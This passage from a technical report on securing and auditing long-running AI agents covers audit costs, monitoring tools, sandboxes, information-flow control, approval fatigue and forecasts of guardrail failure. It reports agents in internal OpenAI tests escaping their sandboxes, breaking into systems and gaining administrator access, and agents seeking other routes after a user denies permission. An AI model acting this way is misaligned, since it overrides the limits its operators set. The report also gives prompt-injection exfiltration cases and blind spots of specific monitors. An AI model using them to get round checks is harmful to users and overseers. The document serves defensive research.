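and the second part still grows with the square of the number of turns. At Fable 5.2's prices, where cached text costs a fortieth as much as new text, rereading becomes the larger part of the bill after 81 turns. At a tenth of the price, which is what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, it does so after 21.

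Incremental checking removes the quadratic growth. The reviewer reads only the new text and a record of fixed length, *m*, that describes the session so far. This costs p × n × (t + m), so doubling the turns doubles the cost. The next table compares the options for a reviewer priced like Fable 5.2, with 4,000 new tokens per turn and a 6,000-token record. It excludes the cost of output and the fee for writing to the cache.

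| Turns | Whole history each turn, no caching | Whole history each turn, cached | New text and record each turn | One reading at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $41 | $2.58 | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| 100 | $162 | $7.16 | $8.00 | $3.20 |
| 200 | $643 | $22.32 | $16.00 | $6.40 |

Cached rereading is cheaper up to about 120 turns, and incremental checking is cheaper after that. An operator could also run the incremental check every ten turns. For 200 turns this would cost $7.36, little more than a single reading at the end, but a harmful step could go unnoticed for up to nine more turns.

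These savings depend on how the software builds each request. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so a later review means paying to process the text again. The history also has to stay unchanged, with new text added only at the end. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp rebuilt the prompt at every step, caching slightly raised the cost, from $2.03 to $2.06. With 60 files, caching cut the price of sending an append-only history from $2.03 to $0.37, but sending a regularly rewritten record still cost $0.66, down from $0.74.

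A long history can also produce wrong answers, even if it is cheap to process. With 120 files, the agent that received everything reached the correct total in only 8 of 30 runs. Telling it to keep a running note raised this to 30 of 30. An auditor adding up how much data an agent sent out over a session has a similar task, so it should probably keep a running total too.

### Whether falling prices keep up with intake

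Input prices have fallen substantially for some models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens. PYMNTS's *Google and Anthropic Drop AI Prices and Release New Models* reported that the price fell to $5 with Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Opus 5.5 costs $4. If Opus 5.5 splits the same text into 30% more tokens than Opus 4.1, the price of reading a document fell by about 65% rather than 73%.

Reading with the most capable models has not become cheaper, although today's models are much better at it. In May 2024, Willison noted a price of $7 per million tokens for long inputs to Gemini 1.5 Pro, close to what Fable 5.2 costs now. Prices can also rise. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027.

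These price cuts are small compared with how much more a model may read. Going from one full context window to a billion-token job would be a thousandfold increase, so the total cost of auditing the longest runs will probably rise.

However, an operator who can pay for an agent can also pay for a reviewer to read the agent's input once at the same price per token, no matter how long the session is. The agent has to process every new token at full price at least once, so this reading can't cost more than the agent's own input. Total cost is therefore not the best measure of whether an operator can afford an audit.

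Still, auditing is becoming more expensive relative to running the agent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut the price of referring back to processed text by 75%. That price has fallen further with Fable 5.2, to $0.20 per million tokens from $1 for Fable 5, while the price of new input fell only from $10 to $8. For a 200-turn session like the one above, the agent's input now costs about $22, down from $88, and an independent reading costs $6.40, down from $8. The audit's cost has therefore risen from 9% to 29% of the agent's input bill. An operator who budgets for oversight as a fixed share of running costs could check less of each session.

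Human time isn't getting cheaper at a comparable rate. Reviewers can use cheap probes and cascades to decide where to look, but they also have to read the false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the text in a billion-token job, reviewers spend another 52 hours reading a million tokens of false alarms.

### Reports that people can navigate

The UK AI Security Institute has built a tool for evaluators who cannot read whole runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool in October and demonstrated it on a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent tried to write a machine learning paper. The agent's subagents generated 89% of the tokens.

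Transect arranges the run on a timeline of turns. Ordinary code extracts recorded facts, such as token use, compactions and messages from human operators. Language models then label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator has defined. The labels link to the original passages, so a reviewer can check them.

In the demonstration, Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. Only two ended up labelled as forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the labelling missed some because each output could have only one main label. A reviewer can quickly check those two outputs, but ruling out missed hypotheses would require checking the other 578.

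Pilditch and colleagues warn that using models to analyse transcripts gives analysts a lot of freedom. An analyst chooses the judging model, the wording of the categories, how much text to judge at once and which statistics to run on the results. Each choice may be defensible, but different choices can produce different findings, and analysts may settle on the findings that support what they already believed. With three options for each choice, there are 81 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a pattern that isn't real, the chance of at least one false finding would be 98%. The true figure would be lower because analyses of the same run overlap. However, a reader who sees only the final report can't know how many versions the analyst tried.

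Transect therefore keeps the judges' settings and decisions, and its designers advise fixing the categories before analysing runs that will be compared. Analysts can also replace the category names with neutral codes to test whether the names influence the labels. These steps don't show that the labels are correct. All five labels matched for 82% of the outputs, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Transect even displays a warning when average agreement exceeds 95%.

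Its default settings would be a poor fit for a security audit. The built-in labeller divides a run into phases by reading up to 300 characters of each message and of the recorded reasoning, along with delegation instructions and the names of the tools used. It doesn't read the tools' output, where an injection usually arrives. The demonstration used custom labellers that read each output in full, but the standard method for labelling subagents uses only their instructions. If a subagent was told to survey the literature and did something else, its label would still describe a literature survey.

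The demonstration did not measure how much reviewing time Transect saves or how many problems its users miss. It is therefore good evidence that a person can get an overview of 13 million tokens, but not that they would find a single dangerous action in them.

### A running record of the session

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's live trace model, published in September, avoids rereading by keeping a structured record. As each event arrives, the software updates the agent's current goal, its pending actions, the files it has touched, its costs and other running totals. It then produces a short view of this record for people and another for the agent. Processing 104 megabytes of logs takes 0.4 seconds.

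To test the view as a monitoring tool, the researchers asked two Claude models 70 questions about 12 of their own work sessions. The six types of question included which files the agent had touched and what the user had last requested. Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 with the view and 0.48 with the raw log. The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 with the view. The view used about 14 to 15 times fewer input tokens than the raw log but cost only five to seven times less, because output and other costs did not shrink as much.

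The comparison is less impressive than it looks from the scores. The models that read the raw log were given only its last 100,000 characters, less than 1% of the median log's roughly 11 million. They did well on the user's latest request (0.83), which tends to appear near the end, and very badly on the list of files touched (0.13 to 0.20), which requires the whole session. A full log was too long for any of the models' windows, but a reader that could search it, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test, might have done much better.

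Pakhomov and Nijkamp also designed the questions and the view together, so the view displays the requested facts by name. A simple program could look up nearly all the answers in the record without a language model. They acknowledge this and regard the token saving as the result most likely to carry over to other uses, provided the record covers what the reader wants to know. None of the six question types concerned harm. An auditor looking for an injection or a leaked password would gain little from the view unless the record included signs of them.

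The sample was small, and the researchers chose sessions by size, which favours the view. The record also left out the subagents' activity, which would have been most of the work in a run like the one in the Transect demonstration.

### What a summary can leave out

An audit based on a summary can fail at two points. If the summary keeps evidence of harm with probability *a*, and a reviewer who sees the evidence recognises it with probability *b*, the audit catches the harm with probability a × b. If the summary keeps the evidence 80% of the time, the audit catches at most 80% of harms, however careful the reviewer is.

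Reviewers often can't tell when facts are missing. An early version of the live trace model labelled a list of facts as complete after the software had dropped some of them. In another test, a safety filter on one of the models extracting facts from the log refused about 37 of 85 batches of harmless machine text, which left gaps in the record. Developers can make such gaps visible by having the summary state which parts of the session it covers.

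Models have been poor at noticing omissions, which limits their use for checking a summary against the original. *AbsenceBench*, a June 2025 test described by Willison, gave models a text and a copy with parts removed, then asked what was missing. The best score on code changes was 40 out of 100, even though these had no more than 200 updated lines. The paper suggests that models miss omissions because attention can only pick out words that are present. Newer models may do better.

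Summaries can also lose the order of events. An agent that reads a secret file and then contacts an outside website may be leaking the file, while the reverse order may be harmless. A record that lists only the files touched and the tools used would look the same in both cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saw a related weakness when they changed their task so that the agent had to alternate between adding and subtracting the numbers. With 60 files, the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 runs using the record and 6 of 10 using the full history, though the difference could be due to chance.

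A model that writes the summary also has to read any hostile text, and a successful injection could make it leave out the evidence. Ordinary code that counts events would not follow injected instructions, but it records only what its developers anticipated. The live trace model stores a digital fingerprint of each message's original text, which lets an auditor detect later changes to the log. The fingerprint does not show whether the text was safe to read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test their system against prompt injection.

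Spot checks are better at testing the summariser than at finding a planted instruction, because a summariser that routinely drops something does so many times. If it omits 5% of the events it should include, comparing 60 random events with the summary has a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission. The comparison takes a few hours, even when the run is millions of tokens long. It would almost certainly miss an omission that an attacker causes only once.

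## Protections that do not depend on reading everything

Monitoring and auditing get harder as an agent reads more, because they depend on finding the harmful passage. An operator can instead limit what the agent can do after reading that passage. If software stops an agent from emailing strangers, an injected instruction to email them fails whether the file is one page long or a thousand.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that agent developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a downloaded program. In this design, ordinary software outside the model checks every action against an explicit policy.

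### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Commands in the sandbox can't modify files outside the current working folder, and they can reach the internet only through a proxy server. The operating system enforces both limits, and Anthropic says they also cover any script or program that a command starts. Compaction can't remove these limits because they aren't stored in the context window.

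A sandbox works only if it checks every route out. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which tests whether a computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

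Agents can also find gaps without an attacker. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to an incomplete boundary, since nobody had restricted what the package service could do on the agents' behalf.

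A longer session gives an agent more chances to find a gap like this, although reading more text doesn't create one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies permission.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A sandbox is less useful when the task requires a dangerous tool. For example, an assistant that answers email has to be able to send it. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each piece of data with its origin and checking the labels before every important action.

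Two well-known designs from 2025 are CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and Microsoft's FIDES. Both build on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on anything the tools return during the task. FIDES lets the planner look at untrusted text but then restricts its later actions.

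*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES works. Suppose a user asks for a Slack message summarizing their three latest emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger.

1. The planner receives the user's request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the emails.
2. Ordinary software fetches them and labels their text untrusted. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
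3. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise whatever is in that variable. This model reads all three emails, including the hostile one, but it has no tools. The software puts its summary in a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planner requests a Slack message to the user and gives the second variable's name as the text.
5. The software checks the labels. The planner chose the tool and the recipient before seeing any untrusted text, so the software inserts the summary and sends the message.

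The hostile instruction reaches only a model that can't send anything. If the planner had opened the emails itself, the software would have labelled its next request untrusted and could have blocked it, even if it was harmless. A second policy can protect secrets by allowing a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the data in it.

### Why more text leaves the guarantee unchanged

FIDES combines labels by a simple rule. Anything derived from both trusted (T) and untrusted (U) data is untrusted:

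T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted email therefore has the same label as 10,000 of them. The check never reads the text, so the text's length and persuasiveness don't affect the result. In the exposure formula for injections, the success rate *s* is zero for any action the policy blocks, so the risk of that action stays at zero however many pages the agent reads.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a result of this kind with a computer proof checker. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection lets an attacker distinguish only secrets that the twin would also have revealed for some input. For example, if an assistant's job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar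 adds no leak, but one that obtains a password reset code does.

Under the theorem, an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, software permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. This holds no matter how many untrusted items the agent reads or how long they are. The tools must be revoked at that first read because if the agent reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, the injection can act before the restriction takes effect.

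The proof requires that each injection trigger a single tool call, that the model not use a secret to decide when to obey, and that every call pass through the check. The attacker may see the content and order of messages but not their timing, and must not be able to write to any source the system trusts. A trusted calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders would break this last condition. These conditions concern how the developer built the system, so a developer can check them once rather than at every input length.

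The theorem also says nothing about usefulness. As Dongol points out, a system that denied every request would satisfy it.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded when there was no defence, and none succeeded with the label checks on. This is better evidence than finding no successful attacks in an ordinary test, because the design shows why the attacks failed. The checks alone stopped them even with a basic planner that read everything. Hiding text in variables mainly keeps the agent useful.

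The next table shows how many tasks agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed when nobody was attacking. A task is data-dependent if the right steps depend on what the tools return.

| Type of task | Data-dependent tasks | No defence | Label checks, basic planner | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 10% | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 44% | 96% | 38% | 56% |
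| Slack messaging | 43% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

The loss is largest where many tasks are data-dependent, such as "Pay the bill in this file." These tasks require the planner to act on untrusted text, which the policy forbids. A better model doesn't remove this conflict. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% to 68% in travel but only from 53% to 56% in banking.

Long tasks may suffer more than these short ones. An agent that reads for hours usually does so because its next step depends on what it finds. A research agent, for example, can't plan all its steps before opening the first source.

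### Corrupted answers

The quarantined model can still follow an injection and write a false summary, though it can't send mail. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't stop attacks that only alter text, such as one in AgentDojo that makes the assistant praise a particular destination. FIDES does keep the untrusted label on that text, so an application could warn the user.

This does little to stop hidden instructions in scientific papers and résumés. An AI reviewer's whole output is a judgment of untrusted text, so a hidden instruction could still raise a paper's score even if the reviewer had no tools. The chance that at least one answer is corrupted still grows with the number of documents the reviewer reads.

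A corrupted answer can also lead to an action. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers yes or no, and the planner books the room if the answer is yes. FIDES can allow such answers to influence actions because a yes or no carries one bit of information, too little for an instruction. But a planted review could still change the answer and cause a booking the user didn't want.

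These bits add up over a long task. An attacker who controls 20 yes-or-no answers can choose among about a million (2^20) combinations. That may be harmless if each answer only sorts a document into a folder, but it could be serious if the planner uses the answers to choose what to read, whom to contact and what to buy.

### Labels that spread

A language model mixes everything in its input, so software can't tell which passage influenced which word of the output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries all the labels of the input. Over a long session, this can leave nearly everything labeled untrusted.

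Suppose each item an agent reads has an independent 1% chance of being untrusted. A summary of 16 items then has an 85% chance (0.99^16) of being fully trusted. For 500 items, enough to fill a million-token window, the chance is 0.7%. Secrecy labels spread in a similar way, because something derived from several documents may go only to people allowed to read all of them. If a colleague has an independent 90% chance of having access to each document, the chance that they are allowed to see a summary of 50 documents is about 0.5%.

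The guarantee holds, but the agent can do less and less. Hiding untrusted text in variables delays this loss, because the planner's context stays trusted until the planner opens a variable.

Developers can also try to attach fewer labels, for example by working out which inputs influenced an output and dropping the labels of the rest. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes work of this kind as a response to "label creep". But influence is hard to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that software has to follow information through paraphrases, through decisions it helped to cause, and through memory that lasts from one session to the next. Their NeuroTaint system does this after the fact, so it is more useful for auditing than for blocking an action. If a model estimates the influence, its estimate may well become less reliable as inputs grow, and the protection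 would again depend on input length.

### Approvals multiply with actions

When a policy blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. The number of requests grows with the number of actions. If an agent takes *n* actions and a share *a* of them needs approval, the user gets *n* × *a* requests.

The table assumes that half of all steps need approval and that a person spends 15 seconds on each approval. It also shows the effect of letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic figures that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

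| Job | Prompts | Time | Prompts with sandbox | Time with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10 | 2.5 minutes | 1.6 | 24 seconds |
| 200 steps | 100 | 25 minutes | 16 | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 helpers, 200 steps each | 100,000 | 417 hours | 16,000 | 67 hours |

The sandbox makes a big difference, but a job about six times as long brings the number of prompts back to where it was.

People also become less careful as they see more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, by which point approval offered almost no protection.

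Anthropic ran this study to support a product that replaces manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But other evidence supports the study's findings. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

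Letting users write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under such rules took 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, 133 of which users had approved when prompted.

Even an alert reviewer can misjudge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to send a file looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent put in it 150 steps earlier. Longer sessions put more steps between a request and the evidence needed to judge it.

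Protection also depends on exactly what a person approves. Dongol gives the example of a user who approves an email reply. If the approval covers the email tool in general, an injection can make the agent send private data with that tool before it sends the reply. Approving only the exact text of the reply prevents this attack.

Label tracking reduces approvals because the agent asks only about actions that fail the policy. Kolluri and colleagues ran agents on OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals needed for all the AgentDojo tasks each agent completed. An agent that asked about every important action needed 48 on average, one with label checks needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) measured a similar load of 0.75 prompts per harmless task on the same benchmark.

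Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' design, can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions, and if it lists 1,000, one endorsement would replace 1,000 approvals. But the user then vouches for everything in the document, including any hidden instruction. Endorsing a million-token file responsibly would take about 52 hours of reading, so this method again relies on the human audit it was supposed to avoid.

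Having users approve a plan may be a better compromise. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look at plans more carefully. A plan made before the agent reads any untrusted content is also safe from injections in what the agent reads later, but it can't cover steps that depend on what the agent finds.

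### What companies have deployed

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is one of the clearest examples of a fixed limit in a consumer product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. It limits ChatGPT's connections to the outside world, so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

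| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images from the web | Off; ChatGPT may also not show images in ordinary responses |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | Off |
| Connected apps | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators decide in managed workspaces |
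| Memory and file uploads | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to network access |

Using stored pages helps protect data because a live request can carry it out in the web address. OpenAI says an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and that some risk of data leaking remains, for instance through connected apps.

Lockdown Mode protects users by removing deep research and agent mode, which are among the features that read the most untrusted text. This makes it a good option for discussing confidential files, but it doesn't make long autonomous sessions safe. It doesn't cover Codex, which can run such sessions.

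Anthropic takes a different approach to long sessions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company relies on fixed limits on files, networks and the environment in which code runs, and has revised its designs after data leaked through routes those limits allowed. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have also defaulted to auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most human approvals.

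Auto mode is a monitor, so it offers no guarantee. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate did not change with session length. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages, files and other results that the tools return. This is one likely reason the block rate stayed the same. An injection in a web page can't reach the classifier directly, and a million tokens of web pages add only the calls that fetched them to its input. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the classifier missed 17%.

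GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code uses a simpler rule, according to Kolluri and colleagues. It can run read-only tools without asking, but the user has to approve the others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that Codex and Copilot also approve some actions automatically inside a sandbox.

### Splitting the reading among helper models

An agent with too much to read can divide the material among helper models. Whether this keeps an injection from spreading depends on what the helpers can do and what they are allowed to send back.

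*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a safe way to divide work among models, called map-reduce. To find invoices in a folder, the system gives each file to a separate model, which returns only whether the file contains an invoice. Ordinary software checks that the answer has the required form before another model uses it. If one file in 1,000 contains an injection, the attacker controls one yes-or-no answer, and the models reading the other 999 files never receive the injected text.

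The software has to strictly limit which answers it accepts. Suppose 1,000 helpers rate reviews from 1 to 5, and 999 of them return a 3. If the last one is hijacked and returns a 5, the average rises only to 3.002. But if the software accepts any number, the hijacked helper can return a million and raise the average to about 1,003.

Helpers that return free text provide much weaker containment. If each of the 1,000 helpers writes a 200-token summary, the main agent reads 200,000 tokens derived from untrusted files, and any summary could repeat an injection. Information-flow control would label all of that text untrusted. Without labels, the main agent may trust a helper's report more than the original file.

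Claude Code's helpers can also use tools, so an injection can do damage before a helper reports back. Anthropic runs its classifier when the main agent delegates work, while the helper acts, and when the helper returns its results. The classifier can refuse the delegation. The final check reviews everything the helper did, because something the helper read may have hijacked it partway through. If this check finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the results but still passes them on. The main agent then has to decide how much to believe after reading the suspect text itself.

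Starting a fresh helper for each document also makes it possible to restore tools safely. In Dongol's framework, an agent that loses its tools after reading one email can get them back in a new session, provided the model keeps nothing from the old one. Shared memory breaks this condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an injected document wrote instructions into the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. A thousand helpers that share a memory are similarly exposed, since a single hijacked helper can write something there that all the others read.

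## Methods for forecasting which protection fails next

A sandbox rule or a label check gives the same result at any input length, but a protection that depends on reading the input may become less reliable as the input grows. An operator who relies on that kind of protection needs to estimate the length at which it will fail. The most direct method is to measure how well it works at several lengths and extrapolate.

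### Estimating a break point

1. Choose a property and a minimum standard, such as catching at least 70% of harmful inputs while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Without the second half, a monitor that flags everything would pass.
2. Measure the property at several lengths, with the same harmful samples, filler, positions and settings at each.
3. Fit at least two kinds of curve, and keep back the longest length to check them.
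4. Solve for the length at which each curve crosses the standard.
5. Compare that length with the inputs the protection will actually face.

Chen and colleagues' LongGuard tests are well suited to this. Average recall was 76.04% at 256 words and 25.10% at 32,768. (These averages cover 13 guardrails and leave out the loose settings of two.) The longer length is seven doublings of the shorter, so recall fell by about 7.3 points per doubling. If *d* is the number of doublings from 256 words, a straight line through the two points is

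R = 76.04 − 7.28 d

An alternative is a logistic curve, an S-shape that stays between 0 and 100%. It assumes that each doubling changes the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. With R as a fraction, the same two points give

ln(R / (1 − R)) = 1.155 − 0.321 d

The next table compares the curves with the measured averages.

| Length (words) | Measured recall | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
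| 256 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 61% | 63% |
| 4,096 | 45% | 47% | 47% |
| 16,384 | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| 32,768 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 360,000 | | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | | below zero | 6% |

Both curves give a break point of about 3,100 words for a 50% standard. For a 70% standard, one gives about 460 words and the other about 500. The choice of curve hardly matters inside the tested range, and the data don't show which is better outside it. The straight line must be wrong at long enough lengths, because it would predict negative recall.

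The last step depends on where harmful passages are likely to occur. Suppose 90% of an operator's sessions have 1,024 words, 9% have 32,768 and 1% have 750,000. If harmful passages are equally likely to occur in any session, the average guardrail catches about 60% of them. If they are equally likely to occur at any word, most are in the longest sessions, and the guardrail catches about 16%.

### Checking the forecast on longer inputs

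A logistic curve drawn through only the average recall at 256 and 4,096 words predicts 23% recall at 32,768 words, close to the actual 25%. The same method is much less accurate for individual guardrails.

| Guardrail | Recall at 4,096 words | Forecast for 32,768 words | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 87% | 82% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80% | 72% | 33% |
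| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 70% | 57% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | 69% | 52% | 18% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 17% | 4% | 25% |
| WildGuard-7B | 14% | 1% | 0.1% |

The average forecast error across all 13 guardrails is 15 points. Chance explains little of this, since there were about 2,200 harmful samples at each length. The forecast was too optimistic, by 10 to 38 points, for all five guardrails with the best recall at 4,096 words, which are the ones an operator would be most likely to choose. Their recall held up well for several doublings in length and then fell quickly, so a curve fitted to the flat part does not predict the drop.

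As in Xu's leak-detection tests, the smooth average hides individual collapses, so it is a poor forecast for any particular guardrail.

Kramár and colleagues' tests on inputs near a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, are a harder test of the forecast. The logistic curve predicts 7% recall at that length. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 94% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 87%, both slightly more than on short inputs. Flash Lite caught 45% and an averaging probe caught 1%. The forecast was therefore about right for the averaging probe but far too low for the three Gemini models.

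General tests of effective length would not have predicted Flash's result either. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 80% accurate at about 18,000 tokens in one setting and 142,000 in another. As forecasts of Flash's break point as a monitor, both figures would have been at least six times too low. Spotting a request for help with a cyberattack is probably easier than picking one of several near-identical passages.

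The LongGuard and Gemini tests differ in the kinds of harm, the position of the harmful passage and the text around it, among other things, so neither refutes the other. The surrounding text alone can make a large difference. When Chen and colleagues put the same harmful samples into three kinds of filler, average recall for six guardrails fell below 50% at about 1,200 words in conversations, 2,500 in Chinese articles and 28,000 in code (interpolating between the tested lengths).

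A guardrail's curve also depends on how it is used. On LongGuard, the average F1 score of these six guardrails fell from 83 to 40 between the shortest and longest inputs. When the software chose a chunk size to suit each length, the average fell only from 85 to 79. A break point therefore applies only to the model, design and kind of text tested.

### Forecasting rare failures

Curve fitting requires observed failures, but a strong protection may not fail in any practical test. For example, OpenAI's test of its dots agents recorded no successes among 16,600 attack emails, which sets an upper limit on the failure rate but does not reveal a trend.

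Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from tests the model passes. They measure each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model responds to that query with the harmful behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour may have a *p* of one in a million or one in a hundred, and the second is much closer to a failure.

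The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It gives every query a score that rises with *p*:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, they set the share to 1/n:

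ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

This is equivalent to a power law for the probability at that score:

−log pₙ = C n^(−k)

where k = −1/a. It has the same form as the many-shot jailbreaking curve with no floor, except that *n* now counts separate queries instead of examples in one prompt.

As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest one in 100 queries has a *p* of one in a million, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest one in 100,000 has a *p* of about 1.7%, and the riskiest one in a million about 6.5%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have recorded no failures.

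Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

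Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the highest *p* would exceed one half.

The method extrapolates over the number of inputs, not their length, which is its main limitation for long contexts. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. A developer who tests 1,000 short requests and then releases a model that reads million-token files violates the first assumption.

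*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that the forecast can be much too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. For all 11 language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes fine-tuning models so that their risk scores are easier to extrapolate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts.

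A developer could instead include long inputs from the start and make a separate forecast at each length, but cost is the obstacle. Processing 900 full-length inputs once with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $16,000, and sampling repeat answers would add to that.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using fewer repeat answers. The method alters the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model gives it once in a million, each occurrence counts for 1/100,000. A few hundred samples can then replace many millions. The method needs access to activations, so outside researchers could not use it on most leading models.

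### Classifying protections by how length enters

An operator with no measurements can still make a rough forecast, and decide what to measure first, by examining how a protection's design depends on context length.

| How length enters | Examples | Forecast | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Permission and label checks | Same result at any length | Whether the checks cover every route |
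| Number of items read | Exposure to injections; false alarms when taking the maximum | 1 − (1 − x)^m | Rate per item, x |
| Share of the input | Averaging monitors | Signal shrinks in proportion to length | Score of a typical harmful passage |
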